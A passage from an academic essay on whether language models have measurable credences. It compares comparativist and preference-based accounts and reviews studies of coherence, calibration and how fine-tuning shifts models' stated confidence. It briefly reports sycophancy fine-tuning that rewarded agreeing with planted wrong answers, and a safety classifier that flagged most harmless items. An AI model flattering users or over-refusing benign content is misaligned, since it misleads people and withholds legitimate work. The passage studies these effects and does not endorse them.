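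A comparativist could say that Sally's desires changed instead, perhaps because she came to dislike losses more. But Elliott adds a bet with the stakes reversed, in which she wins $20 if A₁ wins and loses $10 if A₂ does. Sally declines this bet on Monday and accepts it on Tuesday, which a growing dislike of losses would not explain. A comparativist could still say that the value of a dollar to Sally depends on which team wins. Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, shows that assumptions like this can make almost any probabilities fit a given set of choices. For example, Tuesday's credences would produce Monday's choices if each dollar were worth half as much to Sally when A₁ won and a third more when A₂ won. Without some reason for her to value money so strangely, a change in her credences is the better explanation.

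Another reply is to include more comparisons. Koopman allowed conditional ones, such as being more confident in P if Q is true than in R if S is true. These distinguish Sally's credences on Monday from her credences on Tuesday. On Monday, she is more confident that A₂ will win if A₃ does not (80%) than that A₂ will not win (60%). On Tuesday, the order is reversed (60% and 70%).

However, conditional comparisons do not always help determine the exact credences. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, a recent paper by Elliott, compares credences of 1/8, 3/8 and 4/8 in three possibilities with credences of 1/10, 4/10 and 5/10. Both sets give the same ranking and the same conditional comparisons, but the second possibility is three times as likely as the first in one set and four times as likely in the other. Someone offered a bet that loses $35 if the first possibility is true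 and gains $10 if the second is true should decline it with the first set of credences and accept it with the second set.

The comparativist's best reply is to add a lottery to the ranking. Suppose Sally also has views about drawing a ball from an urn of 100. On Monday she is as confident in A₁ as in drawing a red ball if 10 are red, and on Tuesday as confident as if 20 are red, so her ranking has changed. Elliott objects that a comparativist would have to show that every agent with meaningful ratios of confidence makes enough such comparisons. This is a fair objection to the claim that a ranking always settles the credal state, but it matters less for a language model, since a researcher can ask the model about as many lotteries as she likes.

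### Credences squeezed towards 50%

Elliott's next example works even when the ranking is rich enough to fit only one probability function, *p*. After reading too much sceptical philosophy, Sally decides always to keep a little doubt, even about logical truths. Her credence in any proposition P becomes:

0.98 × p(P) + 0.01

She is now 99% confident in a tautology, such as "it will rain or it won't", and 1% confident in a contradiction. The order of her credences has not changed, but her bets have:

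| Gamble | Value with squeezed credences | Value with *p* | Sure amount offered instead | Sally's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 if the tautology is true, −$1,000 if not | 99 − 10 = $89 | $100 | $90 | The sure amount |
| $100 if the tautology is true, $100,000 if not | 99 + 1,000 = $1,099 | $100 | $1,000 | The gamble |

With the probabilities in *p*, she would make the opposite choice both times.

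A comparativist may reply that the squeezed numbers only measure the same confidence on another scale. The philosopher James Joyce has pointed out that anyone who changes the scale of the credences must also change how the theory uses them to calculate the value of a bet. Elliott agrees, and in his 2026 slides he multiplies every probability by 9 and adds 1, then subtracts the surplus when calculating the value of each option, so the choices stay the same. But Sally's choices change, and she acts like someone who has real doubts about the tautology, so her numbers have changed in more than scale.

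The comparativist can instead say that Sally is still certain of the tautology and chooses irrationally. Her attitude to risk would not explain this. In Lara Buchak's theory of risk, for example, cautious people can give less weight to a probable gain, but probabilities of 0% and 100% keep their full weight. Someone who is certain of winning $100 should therefore prefer it to $90. The comparativist has no apparent explanation for Sally's absurd choices, while Elliott can explain them by a strange but intelligible doubt.

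Of the three cases, this is the most serious problem for comparativism, because adding more comparisons cannot solve it. It also shows that the analogy with length assumes an agent has no confidence at all in whatever she ranks lowest. Elliott says this assumption needs an argument. However, his conclusion depends on treating bets as evidence of confidence, which some comparativists would dispute.

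They have a better reply when a distortion does not change 0% or 100%. Suppose Sally thinks three alternatives equally likely but bets as if each had a 25% chance and any two together a 75% chance. Elliott says her credences may actually be 25% and 75%, but here an ordinary attitude to risk could explain the bets equally well.

### How preferences could give ratios their meaning

Elliott prefers an approach that also goes back to Ramsey, on which ratios of confidence get their meaning from the way beliefs and desires together produce preferences. Suppose someone prefers winning a prize to getting nothing. A gamble that pays the prize if P is true has a value to her somewhere between the two, and her credence in P is how far along it lies:

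p(P) = [u(gamble) − u(nothing)] / [u(prize) − u(nothing)]

Here *u* is the value she places on each outcome. If she values a $100 ticket on Adams at $10, and values money in proportion to the amount, this gives 10%.

Elliott takes credences to be real states that help to cause preferences, and he uses that causal role to explain what the numbers mean. This differs from behaviourism, which holds that credences are nothing more than patterns in preferences, and a mentalist can accept his view.

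*The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* proves that preferences can fix ratios of confidence that the ranking leaves open. The proof first uses choices between even-chance gambles to define equal units of value. It then uses those units to measure how confident someone is in one possibility relative to another. If she is indifferent between getting one unit if Adams wins and three units if he loses, she must be three times as confident that he will win as that he will lose. With enough such comparisons, only one probability function fits her preferences, even if many fit the ranking.

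Elliott compares confidence to density. Joining two identical blocks of iron doubles the length and mass, but the density stays the same. We can explain what "twice as dense" means only by relating density to mass and volume. Similarly, "twice as confident" may make sense only in relation to what an agent values.

An obvious objection is that agents who value nothing might still find some things more likely than others. Konek's example is people in a state of nirvana, who are indifferent between all prospects. He attributes to Joyce and Richard Jeffrey the view that such comparisons are judgements in their own right, governed by considerations such as accuracy. In a footnote to *What is ‘Real’ in Interpersonal Comparisons of Confidence*, Elliott answers that a credence is defined by how it would combine with various desires, including ones the agent lacks. Someone in nirvana could be in a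 state that would lead her to bet on rain if she began to care about money.

Konek proposes epistemic interpretivism. Like other comparativist accounts, it uses comparative beliefs and a representation theorem to explain what it is to have a credal state. Unlike decision-theoretic accounts, it interprets those beliefs by epistemic standards rather than as preferences between bets. This could suit a language model that makes sensible comparisons but has no stable desires. But an interpreter whose only evidence is comparisons cannot distinguish Sally's 99% from Bob's 51%, or tell whether Sally's credences have been squeezed.

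### Comparing the confidence of two agents

Comparativists also have trouble explaining what it means for one person to be more confident than another. If Ann puts rain near the top of her ranking and Ben puts it near the middle of his, we can conclude that Ann is more confident of rain only by assuming that both rankings cover the same range of confidence.

Stefánsson makes this assumption explicit. He supposes that any two rational people are equally confident in a tautology, and equally confident in whatever each believes least. We can then compare their other credences by how far they lie from these two extremes. Elliott replies that the same method would let us compare mass with volume. We could stipulate that the whole universe has as much mass as volume, and that empty space does too. An object with half the universe's mass would then have more mass than an object filling a third of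 the universe has volume. Although precise, this comparison would be meaningless because nothing justifies the stipulation.

A comparativist might justify Stefánsson's assumption on the grounds that certainty plays the same role in everyone. Someone who is certain of P values a bet on P as highly as the prize. Elliott accepts this but notes that other degrees of confidence also play the same role in everyone. Someone who is 25% confident in P values the bet a quarter of the way from nothing to the prize. Once we identify every degree of confidence by its role, we no longer need the ranking to compare people.

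Elliott concludes that confidence is a dimensionless quantity, meaning that its units cancel out. Relative density, for example, is the density of a substance divided by that of a reference material. A credence is likewise one difference in value divided by another. We can therefore compare Ann's credence with Ben's without knowing whether a dollar matters more to Ann than to Ben. He adds that this fits how people talk, since they describe confidence in percentages and have no unit for it.

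Elliott's proposal is about people, but it extends to language models if we treat a model before and after fine-tuning as two agents. If the old version ranks a bet on Adams a tenth of the way from winning nothing to winning the prize, and the new version ranks it three tenths of the way, the new version is more confident in Adams. This holds even if training also changed how much the model values prizes. But both versions must have preferences orderly enough to measure, which is less safe to assume for a language model than for a person.

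A comparativist cannot say that the new version is more confident if its whole ranking is unchanged. If the rankings differ, a comparativist can say that Adams has moved relative to a lottery in the ranking, but can conclude that confidence in Adams rose only by assuming that confidence in the lottery stayed the same.

### The two views applied to the election

Neither view can tell from the order of the four election claims whether the model's credence in Adams rose from 10% along with its stated probability. A reference lottery and a measure of how the model values bets would give three main possibilities:

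| Red balls that match Adams after fine-tuning | Value of a $100 ticket on Adams | Comparativist's conclusion | Conclusion on Elliott's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10 | Credence unchanged | Credence unchanged |
| 10 | $30 | Credence unchanged | Credence rose to 30% |
| 30 | $30 | Ranking changed | Credence rose to 30% |

The views disagree about the second row. There, the model resembles the sceptical Sally, but its numbers are squeezed much more strongly towards 0.5 (0.5 × p + 0.25, where hers are 0.98 × p + 0.01). If it values every ticket by the same rule, it would pay $25 for a ticket that wins only if Adams both wins and loses. A comparativist, or anyone else who interprets the model from its comparisons alone, would have to say that its credences are fine and its choices are absurd. On Elliott's view, the choices follow from absurd credences. His explanation is better if the same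 credences account for many different choices. But if the $30 is only another number that the model writes, fine-tuning may have shifted it in the same way as the stated probability.

In the third row, the comparativist can see that something changed but cannot say what the new credence is. Ramsey's remark suggests 30%, since Adams matches 30 of 100 equally likely balls. But the rule also moves "someone else wins" from 10% to 30%, the same as Adams, and "Adams or someone else wins" from 20% to 35%. If two equally likely alternatives together have 35%, each should have 17.5%, not 30%. Elliott's view avoids this conflict because it measures each credence separately, through its effect on the value of a bet. His version of expected utility theory requires only that the credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 100%, which they still do here.

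## Whether models meet the conditions for measurement

A reference lottery can measure a model's credence in Adams's victory only if the model's comparisons fit a consistent order. If the model judges Adams's victory more likely than Baker's, Baker's more likely than winning a lottery, and winning that lottery more likely than Adams's victory, no set of numbers can match all three judgments. For the numbers to be additive, the model must also treat "or" consistently, and rewording a question should not change the answer. Experiments on language models provide evidence about each of these conditions, some more directly than others.

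### Rankings from numbers and rankings from comparisons

The easiest way to rank a model's answers by confidence is to ask for a probability for each and sort the numbers. This ranking would be transitive even if the model wrote numbers at random, so its transitivity is not evidence that the model's confidence is orderly. Sorting can also leave many ties. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 gave the same confidence, 0.9, to half of its answers across 12 sets of questions.

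In direct comparison, the model receives two items and picks the one it is more confident about. Its choices can contradict each other across pairs, so consistent choices are some evidence of an underlying order.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, tried both methods on 500 commonsense cases. Each case had two sets of circumstances that favoured the same outcome, and people had judged which set supported it more strongly, or whether they were equal. The scores below measure how well three models matched those judgements, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.333:

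| Model | Comparing stated probabilities | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.346 | 0.522 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.370 | 0.519 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.387 | 0.481 |

Direct comparison did better for every model, though its advantage was smaller for larger models. He and colleagues caution that the two methods are not strictly comparable, since only direct comparison shows the model both sets of circumstances at once. Still, the smallest model's stated probabilities ranked the cases hardly better than chance, while its comparisons contained some information about their order.

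### Relative confidence estimation

Shrivastava and colleagues turned direct comparison into a way of scoring a model's confidence in its answers. They tested it on five models and 14 sets of multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers every question.
2. The researchers pair each question with up to 15 others chosen at random. For each pair, they show the model both questions and its own answers, and ask which one it is more confident it answered correctly.
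3. A rating system treats the questions as players and the model's choices as match results, and gives each question a score.
4. The researchers rescale the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.

One of the rating systems was Elo, which chess players use. Every question starts with 1,000 points, and the predicted chance that question *i* beats question *j* depends on their scores:

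P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((sⱼ − sᵢ)/400))

Before their first match, each question has a predicted 50% chance of winning. In this version of Elo, the winner of that match rises to 1,200 points and the loser falls to 800. A 400-point lead gives a predicted chance of 91%, so if the same two questions were matched again, the higher-rated question would gain only 36 points for a win but lose 364 for a loss.

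The Bradley–Terry model uses all the matches at once. It gives each question a positive score and predicts that *i* beats *j* with probability sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ), so a question with a score of 3 should beat one with a score of 1 in 75% of matches. It finds the scores that make the actual results most likely, with a small penalty for extreme scores. A third system, TrueSkill, also tracks the uncertainty in each score.

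The table compares TrueSkill scores with confidence that the models stated as a number, by how well each separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC):

| Model | Stated once | Stated 15 times and combined | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.575 | 0.774 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.627 | 0.700 | 0.713 |
| GPT-4o | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 |

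Comparisons beat a single stated number for all five models, but beat repeated numbers for only two. Repetition alone raised the average AUROC from 0.645 to 0.741, and comparisons raised it to 0.753, so much of the benefit may come from asking many times. Comparisons did better on the paper's main measure, beating repeated numbers for four of the five models. That measure averages a model's accuracy as it skips more and more of its least confident answers.

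GPT-4o's comparisons of confidence seem to have depended partly on its answers, not just on which question was easier. When it instead compared the difficulty of the questions, without seeing its answers, its average on the main measure fell from 87.2% to 81.9%.

### Where the scores get their scale

A score of 0.7 from this method is not a probability, though it looks like one. Elo's predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 500 points to every question's score doesn't change them. The 400 in the formula is also a convention, since doubling both it and all the differences would give the same predictions. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, derive a similar result for Bradley–Terry scores in logarithmic form. If the probabilities in the comparisons fit the model perfectly, changing their temperature multiplies all the scores by the same factor and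 doesn't change the ranking.

Even the relative sizes of the gaps between scores depend on the rating system, which infers how far apart two questions are from how consistently the language model ranks one above the other. Suppose the language model always ranks Clark above Baker and Baker above Adams. Only the penalty for extreme scores would then keep a Bradley–Terry model from pushing the three scores apart without limit. Credences of 60%, 20% and 10% would produce the same rankings as credences of 60%, 29% and 1%, so the scores could not distinguish the two cases.

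Rescaling adds another convention. It assigns 0 to the question a model is least confident about and 1 to the one it is most confident about, even if those confidence levels are 90% and 99%.

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) treats such scores as probabilities. The study gave six models questions about 37 programming languages, rescaled their Elo scores to run from 0 to 1, and subtracted the share of correct answers to measure overconfidence. But in Elo the winner normally gains as many points as the loser loses, so the average score stays at its starting value however confident the model is. After rescaling, that average may well be near 0.5. A model that was nearly always right would then look underconfident, and one that was usually wrong would look overconfident. The study finds this pattern. It also finds that weaker models are overconfident when measured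 by their stated confidence, which does not have this problem, but the apparent underconfidence of the strongest models could come from the rescaling.

Events of known chance, such as lotteries, would give the scores a fixed reference. Shrivastava and colleagues compared questions only with each other, but a researcher could add lotteries to the same tournament and ask the model which of two events is more likely. The method would work only if the model ranked lotteries sensibly and made few circular choices.

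### Circular choices and the order of the options

Shrivastava and colleagues mention that the models' choices were occasionally circular but do not give a rate. A model that chose at random would make circular choices in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of wins and losses among three items are circular. A rate of 10% would be better than chance but still far from a reliable ranking.

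A model may also favour whichever option comes first. Suppose it gives Adams a 70% chance of being the likelier winner when the question names Adams first, but only 40% when the question names Baker first. Qian and colleagues correct for this by averaging over both orders, which here gives Adams (0.70 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.55. In their study, language models compared the quality of texts, and the models' probabilities often did not fit any single ranking. Judgements of confidence might be more or less consistent than these judgements of quality.

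A bias towards the first option would also affect a reference lottery. The number of red balls that matched Adams would be higher when the question named Adams first than when it named the lottery first. Asking in both orders would give two numbers, and the difference between them would show how precise the measurement was.

### Whether the order follows the evidence

A ranking can be free of cycles and still be arbitrary. A test by He and colleagues checked whether models rated an outcome as at least as likely when favourable factors were added to those already present. For example, a loan application with stable employment and a good credit history should get at least as high a rating as one with only stable employment. The models gave their ratings in words, on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

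The models' ratings were consistent with this order in 87.6% of 7,680 pairs. The rate ranged from 80.8% for the smallest model on stock prices to 94.2% for the largest on commonsense questions. Ties counted as correct, which makes these rates less impressive. A model that answered "likely" every time would score 100%, and one that chose among the seven steps at random would score about 57%. The models also gave their ratings in words, so the test does not establish that their stated percentages would keep the same order.

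*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* finds a similar contrast between order and amount, using probes instead of stated numbers. For each statement a model seems to believe, the study estimates how often the belief would survive if the model assumed another statement it does not reject. Two estimation methods gave positively correlated rankings in every setting, but one gave scores much closer to 1. The ranking therefore seems to partly reflect the model, while the scores depend heavily on the method. This is only indirect evidence about credences, because a belief can be strong but easy to dislodge.

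### Separate conversations and a single dialogue

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three rules on forecasts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B, with ten scenarios for each rule. Some of Gemini's answers in separate conversations broke them badly:

| Rule | One question | Related question |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan by a given date: 35% | China does not: 88% |
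| A broader event is at least as likely as a narrower one | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbas: 60% | Russia controls at least 75%: 80% |
| Rewording does not change the probability | At least 1,000 deaths in conflict between India and Pakistan: 3% | The death toll reaches four figures: 10% |

When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, the three models broke nearly every rule in more than half of the scenarios. All three did much better when the questions were asked in a single conversation. Gemini then failed in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma in one.

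Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting common representation to keep their answers consistent across conversations. That may be right, but their test counts any deviation as a failure and allows some randomness in the answers, so a model with stable credences would often fail if its stated numbers varied by a few points. By a similarly strict standard, at most 0.21% of the pairs in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* were exactly coherent, although the typical adjustment needed to make a pair coherent was 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points, depending on the subject. One of the rewordings is also doubtful, because a court can "block" a rule temporarily without "striking it down". But Gemini's two numbers for Taiwan add up to 123%, which is hard to explain by a few points of random variation.

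Coherent probabilities within a single dialogue are weaker evidence of coherent credences than they seem, because a model can calculate later answers from earlier ones. After writing 35% for a blockade, it can subtract that from 100% to get 65% for no blockade. If it answered the four election questions in one dialogue, it might likewise use arithmetic to make its answers consistent. Asking the questions in separate conversations is a better test of whether the network has a stable credence in Adams. A model might instead form new credences in each conversation and keep them coherent only within it, in which case it would have no single credence in Adams.

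### Errors larger than random variation

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) measured the size of the violations and compared it with the variation between repeated answers. They used 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three. For example, an item could be a pair of sentences where the second might follow from the first, contradict it or do neither. In separate requests, they asked whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was one of the other two.

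They tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, whose token probabilities and stated probabilities they examined separately:

| | Jev | Qwen, token probability | Qwen, stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 1 of the sum for "X" and "not X" | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum for the three labels | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |

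Repeating the questions showed that random variation alone would produce an average distance of about 0.013 for Jev and 0.006 for Qwen's token probabilities. Both systems were therefore systematically incoherent. Qwen's token probabilities favoured "no" for both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Qwen's stated probabilities tended to err in the opposite direction, favouring "yes" for both in 47 pairs and "no" for both in 10. They were nearly additive on average but very coarse, since 70.1% were either 0.05 or 0.95.

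Despite these differences, Jev and Qwen's token probabilities largely agreed about which labels were more likely, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The sizes of their violations correlated at only 0.18. Two systems can therefore rank possibilities similarly while making quite different errors in the probabilities they assign.

### Which failures a change of scale could explain

If a model reported coherent credences on an unusual scale, its numbers would fail some of these tests but pass others. One test checks whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. The fine-tuned model in the election example would pass it, with 30% for "Adams wins" and 70% for "Adams does not win". Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5 passed this test almost perfectly, but passing it does not show that the numbers are additive. Detecting the election rule requires asking about at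 least three exclusive possibilities, because their stated probabilities would add up to more than 100%.

Jev's three labels do add up to more than 1, so one can ask whether a milder version of the election rule explains its errors. The rule new = 0.14 + 0.72 × old gives the right total for the three labels, and it makes predictions for the other questions:

| Question | Average if coherent | Average under the rule | Jev's average |
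|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label X? | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Is it one of the other two? | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Is it not X? | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The rule fits the first two rows well but not the third. The last two questions are about the same event, so any rule that depends only on the model's credence, whether straight or curved, must give them the same number. Jev's answers to them differed by 0.060 on average, compared with 0.012 between repeats of the same question. Jev also gave some answers below 0.10 and above 0.90, while this rule can only produce numbers between 0.14 and 0.86. A curved rule might cover that wider range.

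By the same reasoning, an order-preserving change cannot explain Gemini's forecasts, which rated control of at least 75% of Donbas as more likely than control of at least 70% and gave different probabilities to two descriptions of the same death toll. Either the wording affected how the model reported its credence, or the model had different credences under different descriptions. Researchers who find that fine-tuning has changed a model's numbers should therefore check nested events and rewordings as well as sums.

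### The kind of scale the evidence supports

Coherence also requires a model to update its probabilities consistently. Filbry and colleagues tested this with a game of twenty questions, in which models estimated how well each animal fitted all the answers so far. The researchers compared these estimates with those implied by the model's own answers about each animal, taken one question at a time. The two diverged substantially after only a few questions when models answered without written reasoning, but Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions when it used written reasoning. Filbry and colleagues also describe a related test by Chen and colleagues (2026), who compared models' updated beliefs about four fixed hypotheses with those implied by the models' own starting probabilities.

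In another task, the researchers gave Gemma the statistics of four invented proteins and the result of one measurement. By Bayes' rule, the probability was 96.7% for one protein and 3.3% for another. Without reasoning, Gemma answered 64.3% and 35.7%. With reasoning, it answered correctly. Filbry and colleagues report that stronger models without reasoning often ranked the possibilities correctly but got the probabilities wrong, while weaker models showed no consistent pattern.

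The numbers that weak models state often do not form even an ordinal scale. In the small Qwen2.5 models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, the ranking of answers by numerical confidence was almost unrelated to the ranking by verbal confidence. Stronger models' numbers give a rough ordinal scale, which is more reliable when two propositions are far apart than when they are close or differ only in wording. The evidence does not support interpreting differences or ratios between numbers that a model states in separate conversations. Within one dialogue, a strong model's numbers can be additive, as a ratio scale requires, but arithmetic ability may be enough to explain that. The exact answers in the protein task likewise show that Gemma could calculate a probability from given statistics, but an election does not supply such statistics.

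### People break the same rules

One could object that these standards would also disqualify people, who do have degrees of confidence. Support theory, a psychological account that Li and colleagues use for comparison, predicts that people's probabilities for three or more exclusive possibilities add up to more than 100%, while those for a statement and its opposite add up to about 100%.

This is a good reply to the argument that incoherent models cannot have credences, but a weaker defense of the numbers they state. Someone who says she is 60% sure it will rain and 60% sure it will stay dry probably has some degree of confidence in each, but neither figure measures it exactly. It is reasonable to treat a model's stated probabilities with the same caution.

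Models also don't always break the rules of probability the way people do. Jev's probabilities for the three labels add up to more than 1, as people's would, but Qwen's token probabilities add up to less. Support theory predicts that people find an event more likely when its description spells out its parts, so "one of the other two labels" should seem more likely than "not X". Both systems gave the spelled-out version a lower probability on average. Methods for correcting people's stated probabilities may therefore not work on models.

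Some psychologists explain part of human incoherence as random variation around more orderly judgements. This is easier to test in models, because a researcher can ask the same question hundreds of times without earlier answers affecting later ones. For Jev, random variation accounts for only about a fifth of the error.

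## What fine-tuning does to stated numbers and to their order

Even a strong model's stated probabilities form only a rough ordinal scale, so fine-tuning could preserve at most their order. Studies of training more often report calibration, which depends on how high or low the numbers are, or AUROC, which depends on only part of their order. They also use "confidence" to mean stated probabilities, token probabilities, or token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. A finding about one of these may not hold for the others.

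### Why equal AUROC does not mean equal order

The AUROC formula in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), a study of how several kinds of training affect confidence, compares right answers only with wrong ones. The order of two right answers, or of two wrong ones, can therefore change freely:

| Answer | Correct? | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 90% | 80% |
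| B | Yes | 80% | 90% |
| C | No | 40% | 30% |
| D | No | 30% | 40% |

AUROC is 1 both times, because A and B always rank above C and D. Kendall's tau, a measure of rank correlation, reflects the change. It is the number of pairs that keep their order minus the number that reverse, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for an identical order. Here four pairs keep their order and two reverse, so tau is (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33.

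AUROC uses only pairs with one right and one wrong answer, so it often leaves out most of the pairs. If a model answers 70% of a large set of questions correctly, 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the pairs count. At 90% accuracy, the share drops to 18%.

AUROC can also change when the confidences do not. If training made answer D correct but left its confidence at 30%, AUROC would fall from 1 to 0.67, because D would now be a right answer ranked below C, a wrong one. For forecasts such as those about the election, nobody can calculate AUROC until the result is known, whereas tau requires only the two sets of numbers.

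### Rescaling that keeps the order

Temperature scaling is a standard way to correct overconfident numbers. Developers take questions with known answers, find the temperature at which a model's probabilities best fit those answers, and use that temperature for new questions. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, applied it to the token probabilities of six open models deciding whether to flag content as unsafe. One temperature per model, fitted on half of the items, reduced the ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The decisions and the order of the confidences stayed the same, as they always do when there are only two options.

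Training can change a model's decisions, which temperature rescaling never does. Hu also tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B with further training in reasoning, and it flagged about 17% of harmless items, compared with 85% for the original model.

In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied temperature scaling to stated confidence. One of their models, trained only with rewards for correct answers, stated an average confidence of 1.00 when it was right and 0.98 when it was wrong on one set of questions. On medical questions, rescaling compressed its confidence to between 0.38 and 0.62. The same answers still ranked as the most confident, so they were still only 66.6% correct.

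When questions have more than two options, rescaling can change how they rank by confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) applied a temperature of 16.5 to GPT-4.1's token-based confidence in 554 of its choices. Average confidence fell from 0.973 to 0.531, close to the actual success rate, and AUROC fell from 0.644 to 0.623. A drop this small could easily be due to chance, so it may not hold for GPT-4.1's choices in general. But AUROC on a fixed set of choices can change only if their order or ties change.

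### Instruction tuning and overconfidence

Since 2022, researchers have reported that models fresh from pre-training have fairly well-calibrated token probabilities and that later training spoils them. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison on six more recent open models. They compared each base model with its instruction-tuned version, both with and without the chat format, which divides a conversation into turns by a user and an assistant. All the questions had four options. The figures below average their results over the six models:

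| ECE of | Base model | Instruction-tuned, no chat format | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| Stated percentages | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe the increases in the first row as 13.1% and 15.8%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, the error more than tripled.

The stated percentages look so bad partly because the researchers showed the model each of the four options separately and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. A model that always said "100%" would have an ECE of 0.75, since only one option in four is right, and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B came close with 0.71. When the researchers presented the options as the model's own answers, the four confidences added up to an average of about 198% to 315%, depending on how they asked for the confidence.

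This test may help explain why Terranova and colleagues found instead that instruction tuning improved the calibration of stated confidence. A model that too readily accepts the answers it is given does especially badly when three quarters of them are wrong.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured accuracy, ECE and Brier scores, but not order. Their accuracy figures still show that instruction tuning changed the order of some answer options, not only the level of their probabilities. In the token-probability test, the model's answer is the option with the highest probability, and tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points even without the chat format. The top option must therefore have changed in at least 3.7% of questions on average, though the rest of the order may have stayed the same.

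Some of the rise in confidence does not require training. When the researchers presented the same answer as the model's own instead of the user's, stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher on average, and about 11 points higher for GPT-5.2. A comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning should therefore use the same prompt format, because a change of format could look like an effect of training.

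### Why rewards push probabilities towards certainty

Training by reward can make token probabilities overconfident even when every reward is correct. Suppose a certain type of question has two possible answers, and the first is right 60% of the time. Let *q* be the probability that the model gives to the first answer. If developers train the model on examples of correct answers, they maximise the average log-likelihood:

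0.6 × ln q + 0.4 × ln(1 − q)

This is highest at q = 0.6, which is well calibrated. If they instead give the model one point for each right answer, its expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This keeps rising until q = 1, so the training favours always giving the likelier answer and pushes that answer's token probability towards 1.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared several ways of training Qwen3-4B on the same data. Training on example answers gave well-calibrated confidence, which the paper attributes to likelihood maximisation. Calibration got worse with reinforcement learning and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones.

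This push can easily preserve the order of answers within a single question, since the likelier answer still gets the higher probability, but it may not preserve the order across questions. An answer that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time could both end up with a probability near 1, with little or no difference between them.

### What preference training leaves in token entropy

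*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) uses token entropy to give some support to the idea that preference training destroys calibration but preserves the ranking. In one family of models, average entropy fell from 1.175 in the base model to 1.055 after training on examples and 0.776 after DPO. The network concentrated its probability on fewer tokens, but Liu argues that the remaining entropy still helped to identify errors.

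How well a preference-trained model's entropy separated right answers from wrong ones depended on the subject. The AUROC was up to 0.724 on school mathematics, but only 0.599, not far above chance, on TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions about common misconceptions. These figures do not compare the same model before and after preference training, so they cannot show that preference training preserved its ranking. They also measure entropy rather than stated probabilities.

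Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested training that might be expected to do more damage, rewarding Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and using confident language. The ECE, measured from token probabilities, rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference well within chance (p = 0.38). Sahoo suggests that the training was too weak, since the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled cases before training began. The experiment did not detect a collapse in calibration, and without an AUROC we can't tell whether the order got worse.

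### Rewards for calibration can change the order

Some developers reward a model for the probabilities it states as well as for its answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* compares five such methods. One of them, RLCR, uses this reward:

R = z − (c − z)²

Here *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. A wrong answer at 90% confidence earns −0.81, but the same answer at 10% loses only 0.01. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on mathematics, on a scale of 100:

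| Training | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.36 | 33.20 | 71.90 |
| RLCR | 14.46 | 14.43 | 82.36 |
| ReDoubt | 16.94 | 15.48 | 81.05 |
| CoCA | 19.95 | 16.31 | 80.66 |
| DCPO | 12.16 | 14.69 | 78.21 |
| C3RL | 28.06 | 25.44 | 68.36 |

C3RL improved the ECE and the Brier score but lowered AUROC, so better calibration can come with worse discrimination. The other four methods improved all three measures. All five methods also raised the model's accuracy, from 59% to between 64% and 66%, so an unknown part of the changes in AUROC comes from changes in the answers.

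The study also explains why such training can shift the level of the numbers more easily than it spreads them out. Before training, the three models it examined gave confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. The model learns only from numbers it actually writes, so a rare number gets little training. If the model writes value *i* with probability πᵢ, then the rate at which training changes the raw score for that value is

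πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

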